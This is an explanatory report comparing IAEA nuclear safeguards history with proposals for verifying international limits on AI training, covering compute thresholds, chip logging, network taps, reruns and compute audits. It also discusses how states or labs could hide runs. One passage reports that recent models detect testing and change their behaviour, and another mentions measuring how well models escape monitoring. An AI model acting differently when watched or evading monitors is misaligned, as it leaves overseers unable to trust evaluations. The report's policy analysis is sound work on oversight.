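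Bernard Baruch, a financier who led the American delegation, presented a version of this plan in June 1946. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could block with its Security Council veto. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed to proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next.

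Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. This would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, whereas Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs.

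Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Most UN members were politically closer to the United States, so the Soviet Union relied on its veto for protection. The West would probably have led the new authority. In August 1945, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had no intention of abandoning it.

The Soviet government was nevertheless willing to endorse inspection in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes secret cables in which Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection bodies, after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center reads the cables as an effort to look reasonable while denying the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, not as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. Decades later,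 Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

The United States was no more flexible. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. During the talks, Congress passed a law that barred exchanging information with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy. At the end of 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the proposals from going further.

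In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system in which states would report on their nuclear programmes and admit inspectors. It resembled the system that most countries accepted two decades later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected its controls as inadequate. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientist who advised the French delegation, argued in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that such a treaty could have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. Gromyko's account of Stalin's intentions makes that hard to believe.

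The United States also tried to preserve its monopoly by denying others the materials. For several years, it joined Britain and Canada in buying nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, although many American officials had thought it would need as long as 20 years to build one. Britain tested its own in 1952.

### Eisenhower's smaller proposal

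By 1953, American officials thought it was too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of weapons or bomb material. In a speech to the UN that December, President Dwight Eisenhower therefore proposed a plan that did not require such verification. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other bomb material to a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped this would gradually shrink both arsenals. Commercial interests also favored the plan, because American companies feared losing the market for civilian nuclear technology to British and Canadian competitors.

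The shared stock came to almost nothing. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs and reactors, and offered to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. Fischer, who is generally sympathetic to the agency, judges that for nearly 40 years it was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race".

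The agency itself survived. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, the United States negotiated its design with the Soviet Union and then with a wider group of countries. The statute opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in 1957. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so none of the five could block it alone.

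Under the IAEA's statute, a 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology get seats by designation, and the General Conference of all member states elects the rest. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. The agency now has about 180 member states, roughly 2,500 staff and an annual regular budget of a little over €400 million, more than a third of which pays for safeguards.

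### The bargain in the NPT

At first the agency could inspect only its own projects and whatever else states asked it to cover. That changed when the NPT took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

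The treaty became possible because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. According to Fischer, they had decided by the early 1960s that this was necessary, and after 1963 they largely kept Cold War disputes out of the agency's meetings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

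The bargain is unequal. In the five nuclear-weapon states, inspectors visit only the civilian facilities those states have offered, and the states can withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors also cover particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan. All three have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Despite the promise of disarmament, the superpowers kept building more warheads until the mid-1980s. Their arsenals have shrunk a great deal since, but the five have never set a date for giving up their weapons.

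### How inspectors look for missing material

IAEA safeguards begin when a state declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how each facility works. The state must provide preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors then compare the building with the design.

The next step is accounting. The operator adds the nuclear material that came in during a period to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a measurement of what is left. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for" and may be due to theft, imprecise instruments, or residue in the pipes.

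Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. If a container's seal is intact and the camera footage shows nobody opening it, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is interrupted, inspectors must work out again how much material there is, which may be impossible if some of it has been moved.

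During a visit, inspectors count items, check seals, take measurements and collect samples. The IAEA Bulletin (2022) notes that they sometimes travel at very short notice. Host state officials may accompany them but must not delay them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks that inspectors must look for, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection.

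The agency sets its goals in terms of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb if everything else were ready, which determines how quickly inspectors need to notice that material is missing.

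| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

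Accounting works well for reactor fuel, which comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder in a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder. If such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Losses are even harder to detect if inspectors also want to avoid false accusations. If the 80 kg is a standard deviation, they would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg to keep false alarms to 5%. They would then have a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if it was at least 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. Balancing the accounts every month would reduce each month's error to about 7 kg. But a state could take a little each month, and if the instruments always erred in the same direction, the errors would still add up to 80 kg over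 the year.

Critics have long argued that the IAEA cannot reliably detect the diversion of material from large plutonium plants. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* cites a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that inspectors could not meet their detection goals at such plants. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, a university research group, reached a similar conclusion. The group was campaigning to stop the spread of these plants, but its motives do not affect the arithmetic. Seals, cameras and frequent visits make theft harder, but they cannot make the measurements more precise.

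If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board tells the state to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency itself can impose only mild penalties: it can stop its assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend the state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every country. Any of its five permanent members, the same five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto these measures.

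### Iraq: the programme inspectors missed

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material during the 1980s without finding a violation. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting for years. The inspection system had given them little opportunity to look for anything Iraq had not declared.

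The agency responded by asking for wider rights. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to sign. States that adopt it must report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. The agency learned from its worst failure, but agreeing on the new rules took six years, and most states took much longer to adopt them.

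The Iraq case also shows that accurate inspections can fail to reassure a government that has already made up its mind. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, partly on the grounds that Iraq was seeking weapons of mass destruction. Searches after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme.

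### North Korea: caught, then gone

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that it suspected held waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

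The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China, North Korea's main ally, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and help with new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

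The inspectors did excellent technical work, catching a false declaration from traces of material within months of starting. Other governments then had more than a decade before North Korea's first nuclear test, but they could not agree on a penalty or a reward that would change its course. The 1994 deal probably delayed the bomb, which is some evidence that inspections are more useful when a state gets something for accepting them.

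### Iran: inspected, then bombed

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step and, in 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

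On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) cites a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

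Inspections partly resumed that autumn, with inspectors returning to many undamaged facilities, according to an IAEA statement (2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, hitting nuclear facilities among other places, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

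By late November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

The most worrying gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not verified it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but also ended the only independent record of where the uranium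 was.

Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit but cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It also worries that others will misuse information about its programme. Iran has an obvious interest in hiding what remains, and Grossi calls access its legal obligation. But Iran has suffered two attacks in nine months, so its fear of another is reasonable. A government might have a similar fear about admitting inspectors to its AI data centres if a rival had threatened to sabotage them.

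Other governments may also draw a dangerous lesson from comparing North Korea with Iran. North Korea expelled inspectors, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, whereas Iran still had inspectors when the bombing began. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea could also shell Seoul and has China as an ally. Grossi told the Board in June that the conflict had harmed the safeguards regime (IAEA, 2026).

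### How well the precedent fits the AI race

The IAEA neither prevented nor ended the first nuclear arms race. It began work 12 years after Hiroshima, when three countries already had the bomb. Nearly all non-nuclear states eventually accepted full inspections, but only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect 25 years after Hiroshima. The tougher rules prompted by Iraq came 27 years after the treaty. China did not join the agency until 1984 or the NPT until 1992. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favours an AI agency but accepts that the nuclear system took decades to build and expects a similarly long path for AI. Amodei, by contrast, hopes to gain only a year or two by slowing AI development.

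A more basic difference is which countries the agency would need to inspect. The NPT mainly stops countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, and the IAEA does not inspect the arsenals of countries that already have them. In the AI race, the United States and China are the counterparts of those nuclear-armed countries, and they are the ones that most need to reassure each other. An AI agency with the same exemption could stop the technology from spreading to other countries while the United States and China kept racing.

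The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted limits on their own weapons, but they negotiated these outside the IAEA. Under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile sites. These treaties are a closer precedent than the IAEA for a pact between Washington and Beijing. But they came decades after the arms race began, and they covered missiles, which are much easier to see than progress in AI.

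Enforcement would be an even greater problem if an AI agency relied on the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. Baruch's 1946 plan would have removed the veto over penalties for violations, which was one of the main reasons the Soviet Union rejected it. An agency that couldn't punish a great power could still warn each side if the other broke an agreement. That might be enough in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

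The NPT also gave countries a reason to join, because the nuclear powers had civilian technology that others wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. A similar offer might work for AI if countries wanted access to chips or models, but it would be less attractive if they could download capable open-weight models for free.

### What one case can establish

The IAEA's history shows that rival superpowers can run an inspectorate together, even during a cold war, if both want to stop a technology from spreading. Most countries have accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive industrial sites for decades, which is evidence against the claim that governments would never allow such intrusion. Inspectors can also catch a state lying, as they did in North Korea, or confirm that it has disarmed, as they did after South Africa dismantled its six bombs.

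It is much harder to show that the agency is the reason so few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. Inspections may have helped, but nobody can know how many more countries would have built the bomb without them. Many countries that could have built weapons also had an American or Soviet promise of protection, or feared that a bomb would make them a target. Fischer thinks countries' sense of their own security mattered most in the long run, more than American secrecy or export controls.

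Iraq, North Korea and Iran are not three independent tests of the IAEA model, because the same agency handled all of them under the same treaty and Security Council, and it changed its methods after each failure. Comparing different institutions helps only a little. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six systems of oversight, including the IAEA model, and cautions that six cases are enough to suggest a pattern but not to establish its cause.

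Hatz argues that the nuclear precedent can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because the differences may show why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. IAEA inspectors check quantities of plutonium and uranium, and AI has no exact equivalent. The history can therefore suggest what an AI inspectorate would need, such as something to measure, access to undeclared sites and a credible response to cheating. It can't show whether anyone could provide these things.

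## Whether AI development can be inspected

Where nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium, AI inspectors could count a lab's chips, visit its data centres and read its electricity meters. Training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model, are harder to observe because, from the outside, chips training a model look much like chips answering customers' questions. Inspectors could test a finished model, but because a model is a file, they could not tell how many copies existed. They could also question the staff, who know what the chips were used for.

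Whether this would be enough depends on the rule. Suppose the United States and China agreed that labs must give notice before any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Checking a limit on training runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to describe how inspectors might check such a rule. Each country would first declare its large data centres and what it had used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared runs took place as described, that the models, data and code met the rule, that the known data centres had done no other large job, and that the country had no hidden data centres.

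If all four claims are true, nobody in that country has carried out a large secret run. But a country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching a careful cheat would be 30%.

Inspectors can estimate the size of a declared run from the sizes of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per model weight for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 35 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the lab would have to give notice. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores, so the agreement would have to specify how to count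 that too.

A lab could also give false figures or leave out a training run. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. When fully developed, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so the system would still work if one layer failed.

Chips could log their own work. Many already have security features that block unapproved software or prove which program is running. More advanced versions of these features could record every large job, which would give inspectors the most complete view. But China would have to trust records from Nvidia's chips, and the United States records from Huawei's.

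Network taps would monitor AI chips from outside. Chips training a model together constantly exchange results, and a tap would copy this traffic so that software could compare it with the job the lab declared. Inspectors could add taps to chips already in use, although the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip.

Sensors could measure the chips' electricity use to estimate roughly how much computing they did. The declared jobs should account for all of that computing. If the chips could have done 10<sup>26</sup> operations over the period measured but the declared jobs add up to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, inspectors would ask about the other 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

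To check that the lab had not invented or inflated its declared jobs, inspectors would rerun a small sample of the work on separate computers that both countries trusted. If 5% of the lab's records were false, rerunning 60 randomly chosen pieces would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). If a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations were split into 10,000 equal pieces, rerunning 60 would take about 17 days on 1,000 chips that each do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. The 95% figure assumes that inspectors can recognise a false piece when they rerun it, and researchers are still working on tests for records designed to deceive inspectors.

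The other three layers rely on people. An engineer might use a protected whistleblower programme to report a secret run. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking. These methods need no new technology, and they could reveal a hidden data centre as well as the misuse of a known one. It is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Other countries would also struggle to check one government's secret intelligence.

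| Layer | Secrets it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by chips | Models, data and code | Basic security features exist, but treaty-grade records are only proposed |
| Network taps | Data and code that pass between chips | Prototype |
| Sensors and reruns | Little from power use, but reruns need the lab's code and data | Power meters exist, and reruns are at the prototype stage |
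| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee reports | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Whatever inspectors may ask about | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can obtain | Exists |

American and Chinese labs are unlikely to let inspectors from the other country read their training code. Baker and colleagues therefore want the data analysed confidentially on equipment that both sides have vetted, so that inspectors learn whether a lab complied without seeing its secrets. They warn that verification without such limits could hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

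### How ready the equipment is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of maturity: usable now, in need of engineering work, in need of research because no working prototype exists, and speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature.

Some simpler tools are usable now. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who try to disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If one job in 100 is a training run and the software is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it will raise about five false alarms for every training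 run it catches.

Electricity use is easy to measure. A meter or an infrared image could reveal a large cluster, but neither can distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need around 7 megawatts before cooling, but BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used an average of only 0.15 megawatts during training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

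Meters inside chips would be more precise. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, not to resist tampering. One proposed design would spread 10,000 security blocks across each chip. Together they would need fewer than 400 million transistors, less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion, so space would not be an obstacle. Another design would put a separate security processor in a sealed case with the chip. That would be easier to protect, but security would depend on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

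Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into wide use. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. An agreement to gain the year or two that Amodei wants would therefore need other methods.

Ansari also argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as it shows when someone has tampered with it. IAEA seals work the same way. Requiring only that tampering be detectable is more realistic against a government with skilled engineers, but a broken seal is useful only if the other country still has time to respond.

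### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

Regulators can apply a limit on operations before a dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer such a limit to tests of dangerous capabilities, because nobody can write a test for a danger they have not thought of. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would block any training run above the limit.

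The time needed to reach the limit determines how often inspectors must check. Ten thousand chips that each do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take about 290 days to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so inspectors who came every three months would have several chances to discover the run. With 100,000 chips it would take about 29 days, and inspectors would have to come at least monthly or leave monitoring equipment behind.

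Better algorithms shorten these times. Epoch AI estimates their contribution as the part of the improvement in leading models' capabilities that extra computing power in training does not explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a developer would need a thirty-sixth as many operations for the same capability, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The 10,000 chips would finish in eight days, or 280 chips could do the job in the original 290 days, using about 0.2 megawatts instead of 7. If the gain is fourfold a year, closer to Amodei's estimate of falling training costs, the 10,000 chips would need 18 days.

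A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Kaplan. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its competitors, so the threshold may still cover many of theirs. It may also cover Anthropic's best models, since "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more compute, as one user pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion.

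Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. Further cuts would soon make the rule hard to verify, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 3,000 chips for three months performs roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

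A low threshold also catches more ordinary models as developers use more computing power. Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, the opposite of Anthropic's advice. Both proposals respond to a real problem, because a fixed threshold becomes too low to single out the largest runs and too high to catch every dangerous model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could keep revising the threshold. The panel would lower it whenever a new model matched the best earlier results on a broad set of tests with less computing power. To do this, the panel would need to know how much computing power each model had used, and labs usually keep that secret from competitors. Under a treaty, the United States and China would also have to accept each change or let the panel decide for them.

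A compute threshold is therefore more useful for identifying the largest projects than for keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach. Better algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so the most capable models will probably still come from those with the most computing power. The United States and China could use a threshold to reassure each other about their leading projects if they kept revising it. But smaller developers could later reach the same capabilities with less compute than the threshold. The user backslashN argues that this undermines Plan A, a proposal that relied on monitoring every cluster large enough to use new algorithms.

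### Watching all of a lab's computing

Inspectors could also check how a lab divides its computing power among its activities, so that a dangerous project could not escape notice just because each run was small. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Limiting the share for AI research would also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power, which it plans to let outside evaluators monitor.

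Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a lab cutting the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. The lab would log every job's chip type, hours and purpose. They concede that basic audits of these logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the lab tried to cheat.

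Hiding even 6% of its computing power would give a lab with 500,000 chips the equivalent of 30,000 chips for secret work, enough for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 96 days. The lab would still give up far more research than it could hide, so the audit could verify a substantial slowdown but could not rule out one dangerous project. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as making AI more capable, because the same experiment can improve both safety and performance. Lifland points out that a lab could also do forbidden work on chips that the auditors do not monitor.

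### AI has no fissile material

Many people doubt that an agency like the IAEA could work for AI. They argue that inspectors can weigh fissile material, but anyone can copy software and there is no unit for measuring capability. Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors can count chips instead, since few companies can make the most advanced ones, large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could work on site.

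The strongest of these replies is that chip production is concentrated. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a register that would track chips from the factory to their users. But Ansari warns that production may not stay this concentrated for long after the monitoring hardware is developed. China is already building up its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

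A new register would also miss chips that companies have already sold, including smuggled ones. Owners would have to declare these chips, or inspectors would have to trace them through old sales records. Meters built into new chips would not help with the old ones unless owners replaced them. Inspectors could fit taps and sensors to old chips, but only in data centres they knew about.

Even a perfect count of chips would be less informative than a count of plutonium. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb rests on physics that does not change. If that amount shrank as quickly as the computing power needed for a given AI capability, it would fall to 1.3 kg after one year and 220 grams after two. Each extra bomb also requires more plutonium, whereas a lab can copy a trained model almost for free.

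Running thousands of copies of a trained model takes a lot of computing power, so monitoring chips might reveal a large swarm of agents but could easily miss a few copies. Baker and colleagues accept that even small-scale use of a leading model might be dangerous. They think records kept by chips, or network taps, might eventually cover such use, whereas power sensors would probably miss it.

A rule about future training runs also cannot recall models that developers have already published, such as GLM-5.3. Inspectors could help prevent the release of a more dangerous successor, but only if the agreement covered publication as well as training.

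### Measuring capability directly

If chips are an unreliable guide to capability, inspectors might examine the models themselves, including those a lab uses only internally. But Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss means a better model. Labs would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss reflects improvements in the algorithms used in that first stage, which a count of operations does not.

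But loss doesn't measure what a model learns later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which might bring new dangers.

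Anthropic would combine several measures, including how finished models perform on tests, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do. Independent evaluators inside the labs would take part. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but a country accused of cheating would have more to dispute, since experts could disagree about how to weigh the results.

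METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of inspecting AI development. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

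METR did at least see the evidence, which matters more for an inspection than whether the public sees it. But it did so at Anthropic's invitation. If the Chinese government could not see the evidence itself, it would have to trust METR's judgement, and the US government would likewise have to trust whoever inspected Chinese labs.

### Trials and preparation

Engineers have begun testing equipment for these checks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting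 the technology, so Lucid's use of independent testers is especially valuable.

These trials are far smaller than the inspections they are meant to prepare for. A rack holds at most a few dozen H200 chips, whereas leading labs use hundreds of thousands. A rack also has a known location and a cooperative owner, so the trials cannot show whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on the technology as "a small group of engineers".

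Verification could start with a pause on training, which is a simpler rule than a limit on operations. Inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running permitted models for users. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that this is arguably easier than checking the size of training runs under a rule that allows some training, but cautions against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. Labs also run models to do AI research, so inspectors might need to know what the models were working on as well as which models they were.

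David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if the two countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. David is not an expert, but Baker and colleagues also think governments could probably get round the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. A shutdown is easier to verify because idle chips use little power, but it would cut off the data centres' customers. Better verification equipment would let the data centres keep serving them, which would make an agreement much easier to accept.

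Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat each method. Governments would also need to build the trusted computers for reruns and agree on who may inspect them. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies wrote a letter asking the US government to support such tools and calling for international coordination in building them, according to Fortune (2026).

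A joint trial could show whether the United States and China would accept each other's equipment, which no company can establish alone. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of an explosion at each. A US-Soviet treaty limiting such explosions, signed in 1974, took effect in 1990.

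## Proposals for an international AI agency, and the objections

Supporters of an international AI agency want it to run monitoring equipment, hire inspectors and decide what counts as a violation. Someone would have to do this even if the United States and China trusted the same equipment. Supporters disagree about whom the agency should inspect and what should happen to a country that refuses.

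### Calls for an agency since 2023

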